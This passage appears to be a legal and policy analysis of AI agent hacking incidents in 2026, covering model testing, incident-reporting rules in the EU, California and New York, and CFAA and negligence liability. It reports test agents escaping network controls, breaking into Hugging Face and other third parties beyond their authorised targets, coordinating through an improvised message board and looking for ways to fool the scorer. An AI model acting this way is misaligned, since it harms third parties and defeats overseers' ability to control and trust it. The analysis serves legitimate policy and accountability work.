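Cairncross objects that any regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. Models quickly outgrew AISI's ranges, so this is a strong argument against writing particular benchmarks into a statute, but it is a weak one against compulsory testing in general. Congress could require developers to submit their models and let an agency choose the tests, much as the June order leaves the benchmarks to the NSA and its partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government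 Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

The case for mandatory testing is strongest for companies that wouldn't volunteer. Leading American developers have already accepted some testing, partly because they want good relations with the government. Under a voluntary system, though, a developer can refuse testing because it is in a hurry, expects to fail or no longer cares what officials think.

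### What a model test can settle about agents

Regulators can learn more from a high score than from a low one. If a model with a simple scaffold takes over a well-defended network every time, someone can build a dangerous agent with that model. If the model fails, it might still succeed with a better scaffold, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with Booz Allen's attack harness.

Low success rates are also hard to detect in a short test. A model that completes a break-in in 1% of attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all ten runs of a test. Once the model is on sale, a thousand similar attempts would produce about ten successes. Testers could run more attempts, but 30 days before release they can't try the tools that customers will build afterwards. A designation process that ended at launch would miss those tools and any later updates to the model.

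The US benchmarks measure skill, which is only part of the risk. OpenAI's agents had the skill to enter Hugging Face's servers, but they also went outside their task to do it. AISI's finding of unauthorised actions in 8% of runs is better evidence of an agent's tendency to do this than a cyber range score would be. But the rate may not apply to other agents, because standing instructions and scaffolds can change it greatly.

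No model test can check the testing firm's list of permitted addresses. The June order mentions AI agents only in its instruction to prosecutors, and it places no special duties on people who build agents on a covered model. Some duties could be added through the selection of trusted partners. A developer could give the firm a restricted model on condition that the firm blocks addresses outside the client's written permission, keeps logs and reports any agent that goes beyond that permission. Such a contract would bind the agent's builder without a new law, but it would lose most of its effect once the firm could get an equally capable model elsewhere.

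## Which incidents must be reported

Tests before release can't show how customers' agents will behave afterwards, so governments depend on incident reports. An incident is reportable if a law requires a particular company to disclose it to a particular authority by a deadline. Few such laws cover AI models. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own, but both are mainly about catastrophes, and an agent could copy files and passwords without causing anything close to one.

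### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
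- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in is not itself on the Act's list of reportable incidents. An agent that quietly copied the booking site's customer records would hurt nobody and leave the site running, so the incident would count only if the copying infringed data-protection duties or amounted to "serious harm to property". DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

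The Code of Practice is more specific. Its timetable, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

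The reporting period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Code also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. A company could therefore argue that it must report a cyberattack only if the attack causes one of the harms the Act lists, and that the Code merely sets the deadline. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, lists the reporting criteria among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

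Signatories have to track incidents over a model's whole life, and the Code's definition of a model includes advanced versions with few or no safeguards. So a company can't avoid reporting just because it had switched the safeguards off for a test, though it might still rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing. MLex (2026) reports that the recent incidents have led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the Act needs updating to cover technology still in testing.

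OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Under the five-day timetable, OpenAI had until 25 July to report the attack, because its staff realised on 20 July that their own test might be responsible.

Agent providers must separately report serious incidents to national authorities, but only if their system is high-risk. The imaginary testing firm's agent is not high-risk, so the firm would not have to tell them about a break-in at the hosting company. Under the Code, the model's developer must tell such firms how to report incidents, and must also look for incidents in police reports, the news and social media. This search might find a large attack but would probably miss one wrong address in a security test.

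### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so some developers will have duties only in Europe. Developers covered by SB 53 must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

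The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

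A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A risk counts only if it also involves the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight" or evading its developer's control.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no known evidence suggests that the damage approached $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The deception category arguably applies, because the agents got around OpenAI's network controls and looked for ways to fool the scorer, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But it isn't clear that exploiting a software flaw counts as deception or that a scorer counts as a safety control. The behaviour would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI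 could reasonably have concluded that it didn't have to report the incident to California. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

California's law covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's does. Reports must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The law's weakness is how much harm it requires. If an agent did $20 million of damage to each of 60 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but its developer might call that 60 separate incidents, each too small to count.

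The "no meaningful human oversight" requirement also excludes many attacks that people direct. In the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people approved the main steps, so a similar campaign might not count as a catastrophic cyberattack under California law even if it did billions of dollars of damage.

New York's RAISE Act has the same definitions. The amended Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start once developers know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

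California and New York can fine only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue.

### What the victim must report

The victim of a break-in may have to report it, whether a person or an agent was responsible. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, an organisation has 72 hours to notify the authorities of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Organisations covered by NIS2 must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The UK government's *Incident reporting* describes a bill that would set the same two reporting stages for regulated organisations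 in Britain.

Officials learn from these reports that an intrusion happened, but seldom that an AI agent was responsible or whose agent it was. Hugging Face, for example, could not identify the model. Victims also can't report intrusions they haven't noticed. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins in its own records, and at least two of the victims had not noticed them.

The main rules apply to the Hugging Face intrusion as follows:

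| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Was the intrusion reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Probably, unless the testing exemption applies |
| Code of Practice | OpenAI to the AI Office | 5 days | Yes, if a serious cyberattack is enough by itself |
| SB 53 | OpenAI to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Probably not |
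| RAISE Act | OpenAI to New York's new office | 72 hours | No, because the law was not yet in force, and probably not under its definitions either |
| GDPR | Hugging Face to a data-protection authority | 72 hours | Only if the breach involved personal data under the GDPR and put people at risk |
| NIS2 | Hugging Face to a national authority | 24 hours, then 72 | Only if the law covers the company and the incident was significant |

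### The record of voluntary disclosure

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, a day after its staff made the connection. Hugging Face had already published its own account, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when nobody else had yet noticed an incident, OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed it weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found it.

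In one such case, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a disused German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings in September 2026, and a day later OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

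A week later, other independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the claim and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki incident either, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

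That reading is defensible for the wiki, since filling an abandoned website with messages did little harm, as far as is known. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated through an improvised message board, so an incident with little harm can still be a useful warning. Under the Code, a "near miss" is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Companies need to include data on near misses only when a pattern of them seems connected to a serious incident they are already reporting.

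California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that much more remains undisclosed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times. OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

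In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It pointed to a technical report, an independent report it commissioned, notices to affected organisations and a new framework for disclosure. It also said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. The disclosures are substantial, but the statement doesn't explain the gap between 27 and 80.

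The gap might be less alarming than it looks. Losing control of an agent in a test is not the same as breaking into a stranger's computer, and some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell without descriptions. The count is also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that never looks. Deadlines that start on discovery add to this problem, since a company doesn't have to report incidents it hasn't found.

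### National standards and the information-sharing law

On 12 November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get important industries to report AI-powered attacks. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, who leads the Defense Department's technology work, gave an update on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share information about cyber threats. Members also considered letting banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

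The standards would cover the companies whose models may have caused an incident, while the legal protection would mainly help victims. Neither would necessarily cover the testing firm, which develops no models and runs no infrastructure.

A federal standard could also replace some state reporting. California and New York can each let developers follow a federal standard instead, but only if its requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. New York would still require copies of the reports. The states' definitions probably exclude the Hugging Face attack, so a federal standard that matched them would probably exclude it too. A useful standard would cover unauthorised access to a third party's system, regardless of the cost of the damage.

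The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is due to expire in December 2026. It lets businesses share information about threats with one another and the government, and shields their defensive monitoring from wiretapping and surveillance laws. Sharing is voluntary, so a lapse would end no reporting duty. Companies could still exchange warnings, but they would face more legal risk, and Constantin expects their lawyers to gain a veto over what they share. Even a day's legal review could matter, because the agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in less than a day.

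### Protecting companies that report

Quick reports help other potential victims and preserve evidence. Companies can easily lose or overwrite the records of what led up to an incident, according to European Commission guidance described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If OpenAI had reported its agents' takeover of an internal server on 5 July, an outside official might have asked why the tests were about to resume. Companies are unlikely to volunteer such reports if each one could be used against them in a lawsuit.

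The opposing fear is that a negligent company could report an incident, claim protection and change nothing. California and New York already exempt incident reports from public-records laws and plan to publish anonymised summaries. If the law also barred regulators and victims from using the facts in a report, a company could protect itself by reporting what it did wrong.

Lawmakers can avoid most of this by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. The Commission takes roughly this approach when it says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A stronger version would bar courts from using the report as evidence but let them order the company to produce the underlying logs and messages. A company that reported late or left out what it knew would lose the protection. Infrastructure operators, who are usually the victims, have a better claim to generous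 terms than developers do. But a utility that ignored repeated warnings about a default password should still be held responsible.

Employees who report problems need protection too. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect staff from retaliation. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but only if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who reported the alert of 27 June might have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

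## Who is liable when an agent breaks in

Once officials know that an AI agent has broken into a network, they have to decide whether anyone should be held financially liable or go to prison. Hacking laws depend on authorisation, which is permission to use a computer, and intent, which is what a person meant to do. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that these laws assume a human intended the break-in.

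Three cases show how far that assumption holds. In the first, a criminal sends an agent to steal a hospital's records. In the second, the imaginary testing firm's agent has permission to attack a dental chain's servers, but it uses a password it finds to enter the systems of the company that hosts the chain's booking site. In the third, a developer's agents attack a third party during a test, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face.

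### The offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking, and it protects almost any computer connected to the internet. These parts of section 1030 matter most for agents:

| Provision | What the person does | What the person must intend or know |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Enters a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information | Intends the access |
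| (a)(4) | Does the same to further a fraud and obtains something of value | Acts knowingly and intends to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program or command that damages a computer | Knows they are sending it and intends the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Enters without authorisation and causes damage | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Enters without authorisation and causes damage and loss | Intends the access |
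| (g) | Gives victims of a violation a right to sue | Whatever the violation itself requires |

"Damage" means harming data or systems or making them unavailable, so merely copying a file may not count. "Loss" is broader and includes what the victim spends investigating.

The criminal in the first case is guilty under (a)(2), just as if they had typed every command. If they want the records for a fraud, (a)(4) applies too. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, treats the agent as a tool because the intent lies with the person who set the goal. Criminal law already treats human go-betweens this way. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, someone who gets an unwitting courier to deliver a bomb is guilty of the bombing. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) draws on this doctrine, among others, for AI.

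*United States v. Morris* (1991) suggests that a criminal couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent picked the victim, as Claude picked out the industrial server at the Monterrey water utility. Robert Morris didn't individually pick the computers that his 1988 worm infected, and he argued that he hadn't meant to damage any. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the law then required intent only for the access.

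The company that made the criminal's model is much less likely to be liable. Under US law, aiding a crime generally requires intent to help it succeed. A developer that knows some of its many customers are criminals, but bans the ones it finds, does not have that intent.

In the second case, the testing firm meant to enter the clinics' servers and had permission to do so. Nobody at the firm meant to enter the hosting company's system, so (a)(2) and the two access offences in (a)(5) probably don't apply. The firm wasn't committing a fraud or trying to damage the hosting company, which rules out the other two offences.

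That could change if the firm worded its instructions differently. Alston & Bird consider a user who gives a broad or vague goal to an agent with known hacking skills. If an employee typed "get the patient records by any route you can find", a court might ask whether the break-in was so foreseeable that the employee knowingly took part in it. If the employee saw in the logs that the agent was inside the hosting company's systems and let it continue, the access would be intentional from then on.

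### Why recklessness is not enough

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a developer could already face charges in the third case under the recklessness standard in (a)(5)(B). They say a company could be disregarding a known risk if it gives a very capable model a hacking task, deliberately disables the safeguards and leaves even a restricted route to the internet, all of which OpenAI did.

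Under this clause, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the access must be intentional. It covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage", such as a thief who breaks into a hospital's network to read records and carelessly crashes a server. OpenAI's staff may have been reckless about whether their agents would get out, but that is recklessness about access, which does not meet the requirement. The offence in (a)(5)(C) requires no fault about the damage, but it also requires intentional access.

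Cohen and colleagues also rely on *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021). In *Bowen*, a federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent against a manufacturer whose remote software update caused unintended damage. However, Porsche meant to reach the car, and Morris meant his program to reach strangers' computers. These rulings support liability for unintended damage, but they are poor authority for saying that a company intentionally accessed a computer when it was trying to keep its agents off the internet.

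OpenAI meant its agents to attack computers that belonged to the test, which it had every right to do. It would therefore be a weak reply for a prosecutor to say that OpenAI did intend its agents to break into computers and was wrong only about which ones. Anthropic has a similar answer about Claude Opus 4.7, because it told the model to attack a company it believed was fictional.

Ryan Calo, who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed, according to the lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). He said the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would occur. That is a high bar, closer to what lawyers usually call knowledge. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*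 (Tucker, 2026) reports that legal experts who spoke to the Associated Press also expected an extremely high burden, partly because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks.

### Whose permission counts

In the Hugging Face case, authorisation is easier to settle than intent, because nobody gave OpenAI's agents permission to be there. Authorisation is harder to settle when an agent has a valid password.

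In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court treated authorisation as a yes-or-no question of whether a person is allowed access, and held that the sergeant hadn't exceeded his. He was entitled to use the database, and the policy restricted only his reasons for using it.

The testing firm's liability could therefore depend on which password its agent found. If it was the clinics' own login for the booking site, the clinics were allowed to access the site, and arguably so was an agent working on their behalf, even if the hosting company's terms of use ban automated tools. If the agent used that login to get into other customers' databases, it entered areas that were closed to the clinics. If the password belonged to one of the hosting company's administrators, the clinics had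 no right to use it and couldn't give the firm that right.

Companies sometimes object to agents on their websites even when their own customers want to use them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which held that once Facebook had told a company to keep out, the company needed permission from Facebook as well as from Facebook's users. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, vacated the order.

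The appeals court ruled on who had accessed Amazon and didn't decide whose permission counts, as Zefang Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary published by Harvard's law and technology journal. Perplexity's agent worked through a browser on the customer's computer, so the court found that the customer accessed Amazon with the agent's help. Perplexity might have received screenshots and sent the agent instructions, but that alone was not access.

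If sending instructions isn't access, the testing firm, whose computers carried out the tool calls, accessed the hosting company's system and the model developer didn't. On that reading, the CFAA's access offences would rarely apply to a company that only supplies the model. OpenAI couldn't make this argument about Hugging Face, because it was running the agents itself.

The ruling is limited support, though, because it concerned a preliminary order and the court left open whether a provider's control over an agent could count as entry in a case with different facts. Wu points out that more agents now run on their providers' servers, and thinks that where the software runs is a poor test of who is responsible.

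Wu would instead ask whose task the agent was carrying out. An agent doing its user's task would be presumed to have the user's authorisation, unless the provider used the session for its own purposes. This test works well for shopping but less well for agents that overstep, because the agent in the second case was neither doing what the clinics wanted nor pursuing a separate project of the testing firm's. Wu does take one useful limit from the law of agency, which is that delegated authority covers only acts necessary or incidental to the user's objective.

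Congress could also change whose permission counts. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would require platforms to give access to agents that their users have authorised. A platform's objection would then count for less, but users still couldn't authorise an agent to enter a stranger's account.

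### Bailey, Kajunju and Ohm on intent

Johnson (2026) reports in the CyberScoop article *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawyers disagree about whether companies can be said to intend what their agents do.

Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present law. Justice Department policy supports this view, because it requires prosecutors to be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff didn't connect the attack with their test until it was over. The policy doesn't bind judges or civil plaintiffs, but the word "intentionally" in the statute still applies in their cases.

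Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks repeated incidents change this. The first company whose agents broke out could say it hadn't known they could. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, nobody can say that any more, so another incident would be at least "knowing".

Anthropic's incident rate gives this argument some support. At that rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can be almost certain that some stranger will suffer a break-in.

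Knowing that something will eventually happen is different from intending it. A large delivery company can be almost certain that its vans will hit someone this year, but nobody would charge it with deliberately running people over. Courts usually ask what a defendant knew about the specific event. Kajunju's argument therefore supports a claim of carelessness much better than a claim of intentional access. Kajunju also accepts that applying the CFAA to agents could be complicated.

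Repeated warnings can also make it harder to plead ignorance. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court may treat people as knowing something if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. Alston & Bird think this could apply to an organisation that runs powerful agents and avoids asking how they get their results. OpenAI let its tests continue after the June alert, which looks bad, but its staff later blocked the routes they had found, which people don't usually do when they are trying not to know about a problem.

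Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, the result "would read like a criminal indictment" with a confession included.

If an employee had written, as one agent did, that the user had authorised only the target server, that would be close to conclusive proof of intent, and US law would often attribute the employee's crime to the company. Mukherjee and Chang explain that an AI, by contrast, can perform the physical part of a crime, such as entering a protected computer, but can't have the mental part, so there is nothing to attribute to the company. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

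Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how an AI system operated as evidence of human fault. Its pursuit of goals would count as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of the care its makers took. The safety features would be useful evidence in a lawsuit, since disabling them can show a lack of care. Inferring human intent from the system's goals seems risky in a criminal trial. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that no person had given them, and a jury could convict staff for a plan that none of them had.

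Ohm also told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under the current statute, Bailey has the stronger argument.

### Britain and the Budapest Convention

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 produces much the same results. A person commits the basic offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to gain access, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so a criminal whose agent chooses its own victims is clearly guilty. The Act also covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that their act is unauthorised. The testing firm and the developer would probably escape liability for the same reason as in the United States.

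The British law also makes it an offence to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking, even if the supplier takes no part in a break-in. This could apply to a person who sells a hacking scaffold on a criminal forum. It is harder to apply to a developer that publishes an open-weight model, because the developer may be sure that a few downloaders are criminals and still think that any given copy will probably be used for ordinary work.

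The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, has a narrower version. It requires members to outlaw supplying programs "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, if the supplier intends criminals to use them. It excludes tools for authorised testing. A general-purpose model isn't primarily a hacking tool, and the exclusion covers the testing firm's agent.

The convention also makes companies liable when poor supervision allows a crime for their benefit. That comes close to what critics say OpenAI did. But a natural person acting under the company's authority must commit the crime, so an agent's break-in doesn't qualify.

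### Suing under the CFAA or for negligence

The victim of a break-in can sue under section 1030(g), usually after losing at least $5,000 within a year. An investigation at Hugging Face would easily have cost that much. The victim has to prove a violation of the Act, including the same intentional access a prosecutor would have to prove, but to a lower standard of proof. The section also bars claims for the negligent design of software, so a hosting company that thinks an agent's maker was careless has to sue under some other law.

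The obvious alternative is negligence, which doesn't require intent. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a claimant would have to show that the company that created, tested or deployed the agent failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Kajunju's point about repetition is much stronger here, because each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that the same standard will spread from developers to other companies that use agents.

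American judges sometimes consider it negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose it would cost the testing firm $2,000 a year to block every address that its clients haven't approved. Without the block, the agent has a 5% chance each year of breaking into a stranger's system and causing $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $5,000 a year, so by that test the firm would be negligent if it didn't install the block. The risk of liability gives the firm a reason to install it, even though the EU AI Act doesn't require it to.

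According to Alston & Bird, a recent California law stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from avoiding liability solely because it acted autonomously. The claimant still has to prove their case.

A negligence claim requires the right kind of harm. Courts in many states refuse to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers, with no injury or property damage. A hosting company whose servers crashed might overcome this rule more easily than one whose files an agent only copied. Victims may also not know whom to sue, though a proposed registry of agents might help.

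Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Many AI companies depend on one another as customers, suppliers or partners, so private lawsuits may be a poor way to police them.

### The Federal Trade Commission and California

Governments can bring civil cases without waiting for a victim to sue. Johnson reports that some experts want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, and Ohm also suggested this at the hearing. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It can be deceptive if a company promises safeguards that it doesn't use. Neither test requires intent to hack, and both could apply to the testing firm as well as a model developer.

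The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this general kind, although some accounts suggest it can. It can usually only order the company to change its conduct, and then seek penalties if the company disobeys. It would also have to show harm to consumers, which is difficult when the victim is a technology company that had some passwords stolen.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 under the state equivalent, the Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI broke this law by testing dangerous models without adequate protection and by misleading the public about it. The state also calls OpenAI's practices a public nuisance, an old kind of claim against conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river.

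Bonta's case depends on foreseeability. According to Smalley, the attorney general says OpenAI used models that it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed testing environment, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state also objects that, during testing and training, OpenAI removed safeguards that it includes in its released products. The state has a good case on the warnings. Removing safeguards is harder to condemn in itself, because AISI's tests also depend on it, but OpenAI would be at fault for doing so when the barrier meant to contain the agents had already failed.

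The complaint covers much more than the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. According to the state, some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Harm to identifiable people should help the state with both claims.

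California wants an injunction, the return of money that OpenAI gained, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as one violation. It would be about $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 or so times OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, and about $42.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions the agents took at Hugging Face. It could be far higher if the court counted every Californian who relied on a misleading statement.

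OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out is a weak legal defence. A driver can't escape a speeding fine by pointing out that others were speeding too. The company also says it has strengthened safeguards across its research systems, which may help limit any injunction.

The nuisance claim is less certain than California's consumer claim. States have sued opioid and lead paint makers for public nuisance with mixed results, and Oklahoma's highest court rejected the claim in an opioid case in 2021. OpenAI could argue that its tests harmed particular organisations rather than the public as a whole. The consumer claim doesn't have this problem, and California can bring the same kind of claim against smaller companies that build or run agents.

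### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Ohm spoke at a hearing of a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Hawley treats agents as products. He argued that if a company makes an agent recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible.

The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes only plans to introduce it. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, lists three main changes to the CFAA:

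- Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would face both kinds of liability if they failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could act against operators and developers who commit hacking offences, attempt them or conspire to commit them.

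The rule for developers would be the bigger change. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could apparently go to prison for negligence. Murphy has said that executives might. The bill would also largely undo the CFAA's bar on claims for negligent software design for agents. Roll Call describes a higher standard, under which AI companies would be liable for "reckless design" and users for reckless deployment. The difference matters because recklessness, unlike negligence, usually requires a company to realise that it is taking a risk.

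Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House of Representatives, proposed the draft CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue (Nicholas Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* adds that the aim is to let people recover damages. The draft covers compensation but, unlike the Senate bill, not punishment.

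The two proposals would affect the three cases differently:

| Case | Present hacking law | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal directs an agent | The criminal is guilty, the developer almost certainly isn't | The developer could also be liable if its safeguards were unreasonable | The hospital could sue the developer more easily |
| The testing firm's agent oversteps | Probably nobody is liable | The firm could be liable as operator and as developer | The hosting company could sue more easily, if the firm or its model supplier counts as a developer |
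| A developer's test agents attack a stranger | Probably nobody is liable | The company could be liable as operator and as developer | The victim could sue more easily |

The Senate bill would have the most effect in the third case. A company in OpenAI's position would know its agents could hack, because it was testing them for that ability, so a trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Neither bill could make the July attack a crime, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

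Liability in the second case depends a lot on who counts as the agent's developer. The testing firm built the scaffold, but another company built the model. If "developer" means whoever assembled the agent, the bill would hold the testing firm responsible, which controls the list of permitted addresses. If it also means the model's maker, a court would have to decide what safeguards are reasonable for a company that has never seen the scaffold. Refusals, customer checks and monitoring might be enough.

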